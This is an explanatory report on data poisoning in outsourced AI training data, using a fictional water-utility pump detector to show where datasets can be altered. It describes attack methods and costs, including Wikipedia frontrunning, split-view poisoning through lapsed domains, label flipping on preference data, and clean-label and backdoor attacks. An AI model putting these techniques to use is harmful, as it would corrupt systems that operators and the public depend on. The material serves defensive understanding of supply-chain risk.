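# Poisoned training data from outside vendors, and what operators cannot see

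## What is data poisoning, and who supplies the data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. It is a computer security problem in which the attacker changes the examples a machine-learning system learns from, rather than its software. Any organisation that runs an AI system built on data that someone else collected, labelled and sold is at risk, and often it has no practical way to inspect that data.

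### How a model gets its rules from examples

In conventional software a programmer writes the rule, but in machine learning the programmer supplies examples labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of a model that decides whether a photograph contains a cat. The training data might include pictures of cats, dogs, airplanes, coffee machines and cats sitting on coffee machines, each labeled "yes" or "no".

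The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training procedure feeds in a picture, compares the model's output with the picture's label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times, until the outputs match the labels on most pictures. The developer then tries the model on a held-out test set, made up of pictures not used in training, to find out whether the model also works on new pictures.

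No step in this procedure checks whether a label is true. If the pictures of cats on coffee machines are all labeled "no", the procedure treats "yes" as an error and adjusts the model away from that answer. The US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain warn in their guidance on AI data security that because models learn their decision logic from data, an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic (NSA, 2025).

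This kind of influence does not require an attacker. For example, someone has to tell the labellers whether a cartoon cat counts as a cat, and whoever writes that instruction decides how the model will treat cartoons. The developer who buys the labels may never learn that anyone made this choice.

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take a general model that another company has trained and continue training it on a smaller, specialised collection of data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works the same way as the original training and also depends on labels. Developers of language models then have people grade or compare the model's answers, and train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The NSA asks for digital signatures on the original training data, the fine-tuning data and the human-feedback data, because all three change the model's parameters.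 It also points out that inaccurate material can compromise later models built on the affected one. An organisation that fine-tunes on clean data of its own can therefore still inherit a fault from an earlier model.

### Poisoning, honest error, silent alteration and drift

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's guide to supply-chain risks, describes data poisoning as malicious modification of data that can affect the final model and its outputs. It treats low-quality or biased data under a separate heading. The guide matches each risk to an entry in the taxonomy of attacks kept by NIST, the US standards institute, except for low-quality data, because that is "not an intentional attack". A labeller who marks a worn bearing as healthy because a competitor paid for it has poisoned the dataset, though the resulting file may be identical to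 one in which a tired labeller made the same mark by mistake.

Silent alteration is any change to a dataset, malicious or not, that nobody tells the buyer about. A data vendor might drop recordings that looked like duplicates, move to a cheaper labelling contractor, or merge two fault categories that customers kept confusing. Each change may be reasonable, but the buyer then trains the next version of the model on data that differs from what it last tested. Most poisoning is also silent alteration, because attackers rarely disclose their changes, but a change must be malicious to count as poisoning.

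Data drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, compared with the data on which the developer trained it. For example, an operator might replace its old pumps with new ones that hum at a different pitch. The training dataset itself does not change. NSA treats drift, poisoned data and the data supply chain as three separate areas of risk, and notes under the last of these that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice. The organisation using the model will find these problems harder to tell apart, because it sees only that the system has begun to make mistakes, and may not have noticed even that.

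Official taxonomies sort poisoning by what the attacker wants. An availability attack aims to make the model perform worse overall. A targeted attack makes the model err only on particular cases or categories. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger; otherwise the model performs normally. The Australian Signals Directorate lists these three under "model poisoning", meaning malicious changes to the model, but its entry on data poisoning describes much the same effects, including degraded performance, bias and malicious responses to a specific data feature.

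Any of the three attacks can in principle use clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the picture or recording slightly and leaves the label correct. A buyer who checks the labels by hand will find nothing wrong with them.

Ordinary data security does not fully protect against poisoning. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders from reading or reaching a file, but a poisoned example can come from a labeller who is authorised to add data, and the database will then encrypt and store it like any other example. Sherman concludes that many risks to AI data are familiar ones with familiar remedies, but names poisoning and backdoors as at least two that existing practice does not cover well.

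### Who handles the data, and what the operator receives

This report distinguishes four roles. A data vendor is an outside organisation that supplies datasets, labels, human feedback or regular data feeds for training. The developer trains or fine-tunes the model. A system vendor sells a finished AI product, and its customers usually don't receive the training data. The operator uses the system in its own work and bears the consequences when the system errs. Sherman observes that suppliers in this chain sometimes hold several roles at once or shift between them. An operator that trains its own model is also the developer.

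In a fictional example, a water utility runs a pump-fault detector that it bought from a system vendor. The detector takes vibration readings from each pump and raises an alarm when a reading resembles a failing bearing. The system vendor trained it on several years of vibration recordings that a data vendor had labelled "healthy" or "faulty". The utility has sensors, software, a manual and a sheet of accuracy figures, but it has none of the recordings, and the contract does not require anyone to tell it who labelled them.

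Buying a finished product, as the utility did, is one of four ways an operator comes to depend on vendor data. The operator receives a device, an installable program or a login to a hosted service. The training data has shaped the model's parameters, but the operator does not receive the data itself. Buyers who adopt a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build) are in a comparable position. NSA advises them to seek assurances from the developer about the data and its sources, and a certification that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certification does not cover compromised material that the developer is unaware of.

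An operator can also buy a dataset and train on it. It then receives the recordings, images or text as files, together with a table of labels, and its engineers can open the files, count them and inspect some of them. The files may come with a provenance record, which shows where the data came from, who handled it and what they changed. They may also come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files that change if any part of the file changes. Another possible document is an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, models and software used to make an AI system, though the Australian Signals Directorate still describes such lists as emerging. Having the files puts the operator in a better position than the utility, but the Directorate cautions that poisoning is hard to detect in large and complex datasets, especially when the compromise happened at the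 source.

When an operator commissions labels or human feedback, it sends a vendor its own recordings, or its own model's answers, and gets back a file of judgements, perhaps one line per item with a category, a score or a preference between two answers. The operator still has the originals, so it can have a second person repeat a sample of the work. It cannot observe who made each judgement, what instructions they were given, or how rushed they were.

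The remaining arrangement is a subscription, in which the operator or its system vendor receives a regular feed of new data and retrains the model on it every week or month. The records arrive as a stream over a network connection, so there is no single delivery to inspect and sign for, and every batch can alter the model. NSA therefore calls for repeating verification and validation each time new data or user feedback goes into a model. This is a demanding standard for an operator that adopted automatic retraining to save labour.

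An operator may depend on vendor data in several of these ways at once. For example, the water utility's system vendor might subscribe to a feed of newly labelled recordings and send out a software update each quarter. The utility would then depend on both the vendor's product and the feed behind it, and may know nothing about the feed.

### How large the trade has become

The business of supplying training data has grown quickly. The best-documented case is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce and judge training data for AI developers. Its chief executive announced on 10 November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and said its network had more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The valuation had been $10 billion in October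 2025, and an undisclosed part of the new money is for buying shares from employees (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta left after a data breach in the spring (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

Revenue is a better measure of how much data vendors sell than valuation, which reflects investors' hopes. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, use financial documents to report gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Foody has spoken of annualised revenue above $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is normally one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so his claim implies about $167 million for June, compared with an average of roughly $102 million a month over the half-year.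 Both figures can be true if sales were climbing steeply.

About 91% of that half-year revenue came from companies that make foundation models. Most operators who depend on Mercor's experts therefore do so indirectly, through a model that a large laboratory trained. This may change, because Foody now offers other enterprises both the data to adapt an open model to their own work and the evaluations to measure the result. He states that laboratories and enterprises draw on the same expert network and evaluation methods. This is an obvious commercial strength, but it means that one supplier may provide an operator with both the training material and the test of whether the training worked. A fault common to both would be difficult for the operator to see.

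A second market has grown around the internal records of companies, especially failed ones, which developers want for training AI agents to do office work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, illustrates their value with an ordinary IT fault. The ticket records that an employee cannot log in, the chat archive holds the engineers' discussion of the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code repository contains the repair. Together, they form a worked example of a kind the public internet seldom offers. The article also reports that Protege, a company that prepares such data for sale, had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by mid-August, compared with about $30 million a year earlier.

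Individual sales are mostly small. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up startups, opened a marketplace for their data in April 2026. By October it had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to the startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. According to the same summary, no company has published tests that compare training on such records with the alternatives. Brokers have also begun to approach companies that are still in business. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) reports one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million in the pitches that WIRED reviewed. The pitches also put laboratories' spending on private data at more than $45 billion, but the brokers have a commercial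 interest in that figure.

Buyers value this material partly because it is messy. In beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, an extract from Forbes, Ali Ansari argues that accurate testing requires the noise of real-world environments. His company, micro1, sells simulated workplaces for testing AI agents. His argument is plausible, but buyers who expect messy data have no reason to suspect poisoning when they see an odd record.

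The largest known sale of this kind went through in November, when a New York bankruptcy judge allowed Google to buy the internal data of Spirit Airlines for $10 million (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The airline had shut down in May. Google intends to train AI models on the data, which includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, remove identifying details from the rest, and let an independent assessor review the outcome. These terms protect employees' privacy, but they also mean that someone will change an unknown share of the airline's correspondence before training starts, with the court's approval.

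## Where can a dataset be altered between the vendor and the model?

A dataset can change at any of five stages: when the vendor collects the raw material, when people or programs label it, while the vendor cleans and stores it, while it is in transit to the developer, and when the vendor later updates it. The order varies, since some vendors clean the data before labeling it, and a subscription repeats the whole process with every batch. The table applies both to the vibration recordings used to train the water utility's pump-fault detector and to text or images from the web. "Buyer" here means whoever receives the data for training.

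| Stage | Who could change the data | Access needed | What the buyer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who controls a source or can post to it | Often that of an ordinary member of the public | Usually nothing, because the vendor never held an earlier version |
| Labelling | Labellers, reviewers, whoever writes the instructions | A work account | Plausible labels; errors show only if someone relabels a sample |
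| Cleaning and storage | Engineers, contractors, intruders, the software they run | Permission to write to the storage | A new file size, date or hash, if the buyer kept the old one |
| Delivery | Owners of the web addresses, operators of the server or download tool | Control of one link in the route | A mismatch with the vendor's hash, if one exists and the buyer checks it |
| Later updates | All of the above | The same as before | A batch that differs from the last one, for any number of reasons |

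### Collection

An attacker at this stage only has to place material where the vendor will collect it, which requires no access to the vendor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured how often this would work with public comments under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many language-model datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with planted ones in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through the same extraction and filtering steps that produced Dolma 3, a real training dataset.

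The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying these rates by the share of random pages with comments gives 0.13%, or about one success in 770 attempts. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 25 attempts per success, provided that each page accepted the post. Even a rate of 0.13% could matter, because all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Planting text through automated advertisements failed completely because the text never reached the extracted pages.

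Wikipedia is the best-studied target. Anyone can edit it, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a badly timed edit is unlikely to end up in a training dataset. Developers download snapshots of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, produces on a published schedule. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot process reaches it. Editors then repair the article, but the snapshot keeps the bad version permanently.

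Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how accurately an attacker could time a malicious Wikipedia edit to be captured in a snapshot. The English Wikipedia snapshots then began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and processed articles at a steady pace in order of their identification numbers. An article reached five hours into one run would therefore be reached about five hours into the next. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour, with a similar uncertainty about when the previous run had read the article. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

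The researchers estimated from these figures that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledged that blocked accounts and limits on editing would stop an attack on anything like this scale. Such limits would be less of an obstacle to someone targeting a dozen articles.

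The 6.5% figure is now out of date. NSA repeated it in 2025 along with the twice-monthly snapshot schedule, but the Wikimedia Foundation cut its snapshots to one a month in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its engineers' public task tracker. The foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, directs users from the old text snapshots to new exports, which come from a different production process. The new files carry SHA-256 hashes, a change documented in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A matching hash confirms that the download is the file Wikimedia published, but that file may still contain a bad edit.

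Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, and the published timing estimates describe the old process. That process still produces a widely used file of current articles, which the engineers have no plan to remove. Developers can also skip the snapshots, because Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers English and French articles as a ready-made dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle. It updated the dataset in May 2026. Developers who use it don't have to parse the articles themselves, but they depend on Wikimedia's parsing as well as its editors.

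### Labelling

Labellers can do damage with very little access. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the most realistic attacker on human-feedback data as a malicious annotator who can change only the label showing which of two answers is better. The question and both answers stay the same, and a buyer who opens the file sees a preference that a reasonable person might hold.

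Vendors can limit the influence of any one labeller by giving the same item to several people and settling disagreements by a fixed rule. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists this rule, the pool of annotators and the version of their instructions among the things that determine the finished labels. Insiders who control any of these have more power than a single labeller. A reviewer who settles disagreements can overrule honest workers, and a manager can change thousands of labels by rewriting one paragraph of the instructions.

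The safeguard also assumes that several accounts mean several people. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on labelling platforms, mostly on Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI. Workers in low-paid countries want these accounts because an American or European one earns more. One contact with a Kenyan phone number asked for a Spanish resident's identity details and signed up through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home elsewhere. He said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. Another, who offered a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

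Much of this rests on sellers' unverified claims, and the reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. The complaint about blocked accounts suggests that Outlier catches some of the traded accounts. But when AlgorithmWatch asked whether the company could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work, it would not answer directly and pointed to identity checks and fraud detection. The people in these groups seem to want wages rather than influence over a model, but anyone who controls enough accounts could outvote honest labellers on the same item. The buyer would see unanimous labels and probably take them as a sign of quality.

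Subcontracting makes alterations harder to trace. A vendor may pass work to a subsidiary that recruits freelancers, some of whom hand it on again, while the buyer has a contract only with the vendor. Reporters who investigated Mindrift, a subsidiary of the data company Toloka, concluded in their account for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that the opacity they encountered was deliberate.

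Some workers secretly use a language model to do their job. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for this reason. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The audits evidently catch some workers, but we can't tell from the firings how many go undetected.

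In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers overlook some cases. Most of the 44 relied on writing style or suspiciously fast work, neither of which proves that a particular answer was AI-generated. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them with no special treatment, so anyone who later trains on those six datasets would get the suspect answers unlabelled.

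Measures to stop workers from using AI are only partly effective. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a dataset whose builders told workers not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied text from the page. The builders still conceded that no protocol could rule out AI use.

AI help also pushes labels in a consistent direction. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled text, some with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but annotators accepted so many that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade models, scores on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 in some categories, which a buyer could easily mistake for a better product.

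### Cleaning and storage

Engineers cleaning a dataset have a legitimate reason to change or delete almost any record. They remove duplicates, crop images, convert formats and throw out recordings that look broken. A malicious deletion looks like routine cleaning unless someone wrote down the reason for each deletion.

OWASP, a nonprofit group for software security, warns in *Development-time threats* that the data-processing libraries engineers use run in the same environment as the training data, so a malicious library could poison the data from inside. OWASP recommends keeping external data, data engineering and training in separate areas, giving people only the access their work requires, and logging changes so that suspicious ones, such as edits outside office hours, stand out. These logs belong to the vendor, and buyers rarely have grounds to see them unless the contract provides for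 it.

A dataset can also be altered in storage. Suppose the pump-data vendor keeps its recordings in a shared cloud folder that its engineers, a labelling contractor and several automated scripts can all write to. Any of them can replace a file without changing its name, and an intruder needs only one of their passwords to do the same. If the system vendor downloads "pump recordings 2025" in March and again in June, it may get two different datasets and find out only by comparing them.

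Version-control tools for data, such as DVC and lakeFS, save each version of a dataset as a snapshot that nobody can edit, so a developer can state exactly which version a model was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus describe these tools as a standard part of the supply chain, but a buyer benefits only if the vendor uses them and passes on the version reference.

*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam text messages, describes a few cases in which the web domains in a dataset's messages had been registered several years after the dataset was first released. The reviewers think they were probably looking at a combination of successive versions, which had added newer messages. Nothing suggests bad intent, but two teams using what they believe is the same dataset could train on different messages.

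Data can also be altered in the buyer's own storage. The NSA advises buyers to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives, to store each altered item as a new entry with the change documented, and to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

### Delivery

In the simplest case, the supplier delivers a set of files, which someone could replace on the server or in transit. For many large image datasets, the supplier instead publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and the developer's software downloads the image from each address. Suppliers do this because the images would take up too much storage, or because copyright or privacy rules stop them from distributing copies.

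Split-view poisoning is possible when a supplier provides a list of image addresses and captions, and developers download the images themselves. Suppose the supplier visits an address, sees a photograph of a cat and records the caption "cat". Later the website's owner lets the domain registration lapse, and an attacker buys the name and puts a different image at the same address. The list and caption are unchanged, but every developer who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's image. The attack is called "split-view" because the supplier and the developer see different views of the same dataset.

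Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of this attack in 2022 and 2023. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. Older lists contain more lapsed domains, but new ones contain them too. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting addresses.

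The researchers also checked whether anyone would have received poisoned data. They bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" message, and counted the visitors. In six months they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To close this gap, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a hash of each image after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular download program added an option to check the hashes. The check protects developers only if they turn it on. Two older face datasets had offered hashes from the start or added them later, but nearly all of their download programs ignored them. Three large datasets released after the research first appeared had no image hashes. The prices are several years old, so they indicate rough scale more than current cost.

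A strict hash check can also reject harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Discarding every mismatch would have removed 1.8 million images, many of which website owners had probably just resized or recompressed.

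### Later updates and honest changes

A dataset that passed every check on arrival can change with the next batch. Cesarano and Monperrus note that any outside source may change its format or content without notice or a new version number. For example, a vendor might revise its cleaning procedure, or another company's system might start using an old field for something new. The change then enters the next dataset unless the receiving software recorded the state of the source.

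A change of units is the simplest example. Suppose the pump vendor records vibration in millimetres per second, and a new supplier sends it in inches per second. A failing pump that used to read 10 now reads about 0.4, which would indicate an exceptionally smooth machine on the old scale. The pump is still correctly labelled "faulty", so a model trained on both batches learns that very low readings can indicate a fault. It may then raise alarms on the healthiest pumps, which could harm the detector as much as deliberate sabotage.

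New labelling rules leave fewer signs. If the vendor starts counting early wear as "faulty", some of the labels change, but the recordings and column headings stay the same. A saboteur who wanted more false alarms might relabel the same recordings. The buyer would need the dated labelling instructions to tell which had happened, and would still have to trust that the labellers followed them.

Sources can also disappear. Wikimedia dropped its mid-month snapshots in January 2026, and the run due on 20 January did not start. One user complained that this had broken people's workflows, and an engineer replied that "we should have announced it before removing". Users could at least notice that the file was missing. If a vendor loses the rights to data on one manufacturer's pumps, the loss is harder to notice because the dataset still arrives on time, but with fewer examples of that make. According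 to Cesarano and Monperrus, even changing the rule for how often software retries a source that fails to respond can alter what a dataset contains.

The vendor might fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning recordings that a program generated. The number of rows stays the same and the new recordings may look cleaner than the old, but they contain only the faults that the program's designers thought to include. Synthetic replacement doesn't reliably remove poison either. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite web text for training, the rewriting removed crude planted strings, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to shift a model's opinions survived.

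Even obvious changes can go unnoticed. In September 2025, one English Wikipedia file grew from its usual 25 or so gigabytes to about 75, apparently through a fault. A user on Wikimedia Phabricator guessed that 99% of people downloading it would not notice the problem. That is one person's estimate, but many downloads are automated, and scripts don't check file sizes unless they are programmed to.

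A buyer who notices a change in the data still has to find the cause, which the data seldom reveals. NSA's rule of thumb for deployed systems is that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model. The rule is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it isn't enough to settle the cause. NSA's own first example of a cause of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, is abrupt, and a patient attacker can make gradual changes by adding a few bad labels to each batch.

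Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view attacks in LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions. By April 2022, five months after the release of LAION-400M, about 175 million of its images differed measurably from the originals. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the websites hosting the changed images. Many still had their original owners or were for sale, and none looked malicious. In Conceptual Captions, one website matched the pattern of an attack, but it belonged to a domain-name speculator who was serving advertisements. These checks required a record of the original images and the ownership history of the domains, so a buyer who has only the latest download could not make them.

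## How does altered data change what a model does?

Because training fits the parameters to whatever examples it receives, anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over the parameters.

### The formal problem

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. Let D be the clean training examples, P the altered ones and θ (theta) the model's parameters. A loss function L measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. The developer solves the inner problem:

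θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Training picks the parameters that give the smallest error on the clean and altered data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the altered data P so that the resulting parameters θ(P) serve the attacker's purpose. The attacker can make only some changes, such as relabelling a few recordings.

The attacker's objective depends on the kind of attack. In the table, V is a set of clean examples with true labels, and T is a set of cases the attacker cares about, paired with the answers the attacker wants.

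| Attack | How the attacker chooses P | Aim in the pump-fault detector |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Maximise L(V, θ(P)) | Get as many pumps wrong as possible |
| Targeted | Minimise L(V, θ(P)) + L(T, θ(P)) | Pass one chosen failing pump as healthy, and get the rest right |
| Backdoor | Minimise L(V, θ(P)) + L(T with the trigger added, θ(P)) | Pass any failing pump whose recording contains a certain tone, and get the rest right |

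In a targeted or backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to do well on clean examples, because a buyer would reject a model that performed badly.

Solving the outer problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate P, which would take far too much computation for a large network, so attackers approximate the solution. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a more recent survey, describes a common method that alternates between training the model and adjusting the altered data.

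### A small example of wrong labels

Suppose the water utility's detector used one vibration reading per pump and was trained on six readings. The healthy pumps read 2, 3 and 4, and the failing pumps read 8, 9 and 10. Training takes the average of each class, 3 and 9, and sets the cut-off at the midpoint, 6. The detector raises an alarm for any pump that reads above 6. This is a simple case of minimising error, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the readings in its class.

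Now a labeller marks the 8 as healthy. The healthy readings become 2, 3, 4 and 8, with an average of 4.25, and the failing readings become 9 and 10, with an average of 9.5. The cut-off moves to 6.875. A pump that reads 6.5 would have raised an alarm before, but now it passes as healthy.

The new cut-off still sorts all six original readings correctly, including the mislabeled 8, which it puts among the failing pumps. An engineer who tested the detector on these six pumps would measure 100% accuracy before and after the change, because the new cut-off changes the result only for readings between 6 and 6.875, and none of the six falls there.

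A saboteur who could change only one label would do best to pick the 8. Relabelling the 9 moves the cut-off only to 6.75, and relabelling the 10 moves it only to 6.625. A reviewer would also forgive a mislabelled 8 most easily, since it is the mildest of the three faults. Relabelling both the 8 and the 9 raises the cut-off to 7.6, and the detector still sorts the original six correctly.

Accidental labeling errors can move the cut-off in either direction. Marking the healthy 4 as failing, for example, lowers it to 5.125 and causes false alarms. In a large dataset such errors partly cancel out, while a saboteur's changes all move the cut-off the same way. Cinà and colleagues cite research showing that random label changes can do much less damage than well-chosen ones. Computing the best set of labels to change is too hard to do exactly in a large dataset, so attackers rely on rules of thumb.

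### Poisoning with correct labels

A second labeller who listened to the recordings might catch the mislabelled 8. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk. Its best-known early demonstration is *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which improved on a similar 2017 attack that had worked 57% of the time.

The attack exploits how image networks process a picture. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the picture contains. The last layer draws a boundary between the classes, like the pump detector's cut-off but in thousands of dimensions. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly identical features.

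Shafahi and colleagues chose a photograph of a fish as their target, which they did not need to alter. Instead, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that it still looked like the same dog, but the model's features for it were close to those for the fish. A human labeller would correctly label the altered picture "dog". When the developer trains the last layer on this picture, the boundary shifts to put it on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

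The researchers ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, adding one altered picture to about 1,800 clean ones. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers knew the network and its parameters, which is realistic when a developer starts from a public model. The last layer also had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so it could fit every example. When the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single altered picture no longer worked, because the early layers changed and moved the picture's features back among those of its own class. With 50 altered pictures, each containing a faint trace of the target, the attack succeeded about 60% of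 the time in one test.

*MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch. But Cinà and colleagues note that attacks based on matching features become less effective when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim's network computes those features. Developers are most exposed when they take a well-known public model and retrain only its last layer on purchased data, which is also one of the cheapest ways to build a classifier.

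### Backdoors and street signs

A backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, whereas the attacks described so far cause errors on inputs that nobody has tampered with. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the idea of backdoors in neural networks and tested it on a system that finds US street signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

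The researchers added altered copies of the stop-sign pictures to the training data. Each copy showed a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and was labeled "speed limit". They trained three models this way, each with a different sticker, and compared them with a model trained only on the original data.

| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
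|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model identified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three versions. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop, but only by comparing the model with one trained on unaltered data. Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor mainly by altering the data, but they assumed the attacker had more control than a data vendor, because the attacker ran the whole training process and could change its settings.

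### Why the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs

Suppose that in the training data, plain stop signs are labelled "stop" and stop signs with a sticker are labelled "speed limit". A network with enough parameters can fit both labels by making its answer depend on the sticker. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons near the end of the image-processing layers that became active only when the sticker was present. When these neurons are inactive, the rest of the network works much as it would in a model trained on unaltered data.

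*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a theoretical account of this, calling it "learning two classifiers in one". It defines a model's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that the model can memorise on top of the correct rule. A backdoor attack of the kind the paper defines is possible exactly when this capacity is above zero for the triggers available to the attacker. Modern networks have a great deal of spare capacity, whereas the toy pump detector has none, since moving its only cut-off affects every pump with a reading nearby.

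Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures of 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model classified only 9.8% of new pictures of these four digits as sevens when the researchers added the patch.

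They then added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, and the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the model almost never mistook the four digits for sevens. According to the researchers, the model could predict the label "7" in the original data from either the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 or the patch, since the two always appeared together. The clean pictures ruled out the shapes, so the model relied on the patch.

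A model can also acquire something like a backdoor by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes "natural trojans", false shortcuts that a model picks up from its data. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show both. If the pump-data vendor recorded most of its failing pumps with one brand of sensor, the detector might learn to associate that sensor's background hum with failure. The vendor could cause this simply by changing equipment without telling anyone.

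### Does later training on clean data remove a backdoor?

Many operators fine-tune a purchased model on their own clean data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model's response to the trigger never causes an error for training to correct. The backdoor weakens mainly when adjustments made for other reasons happen to change the parameters it depends on.

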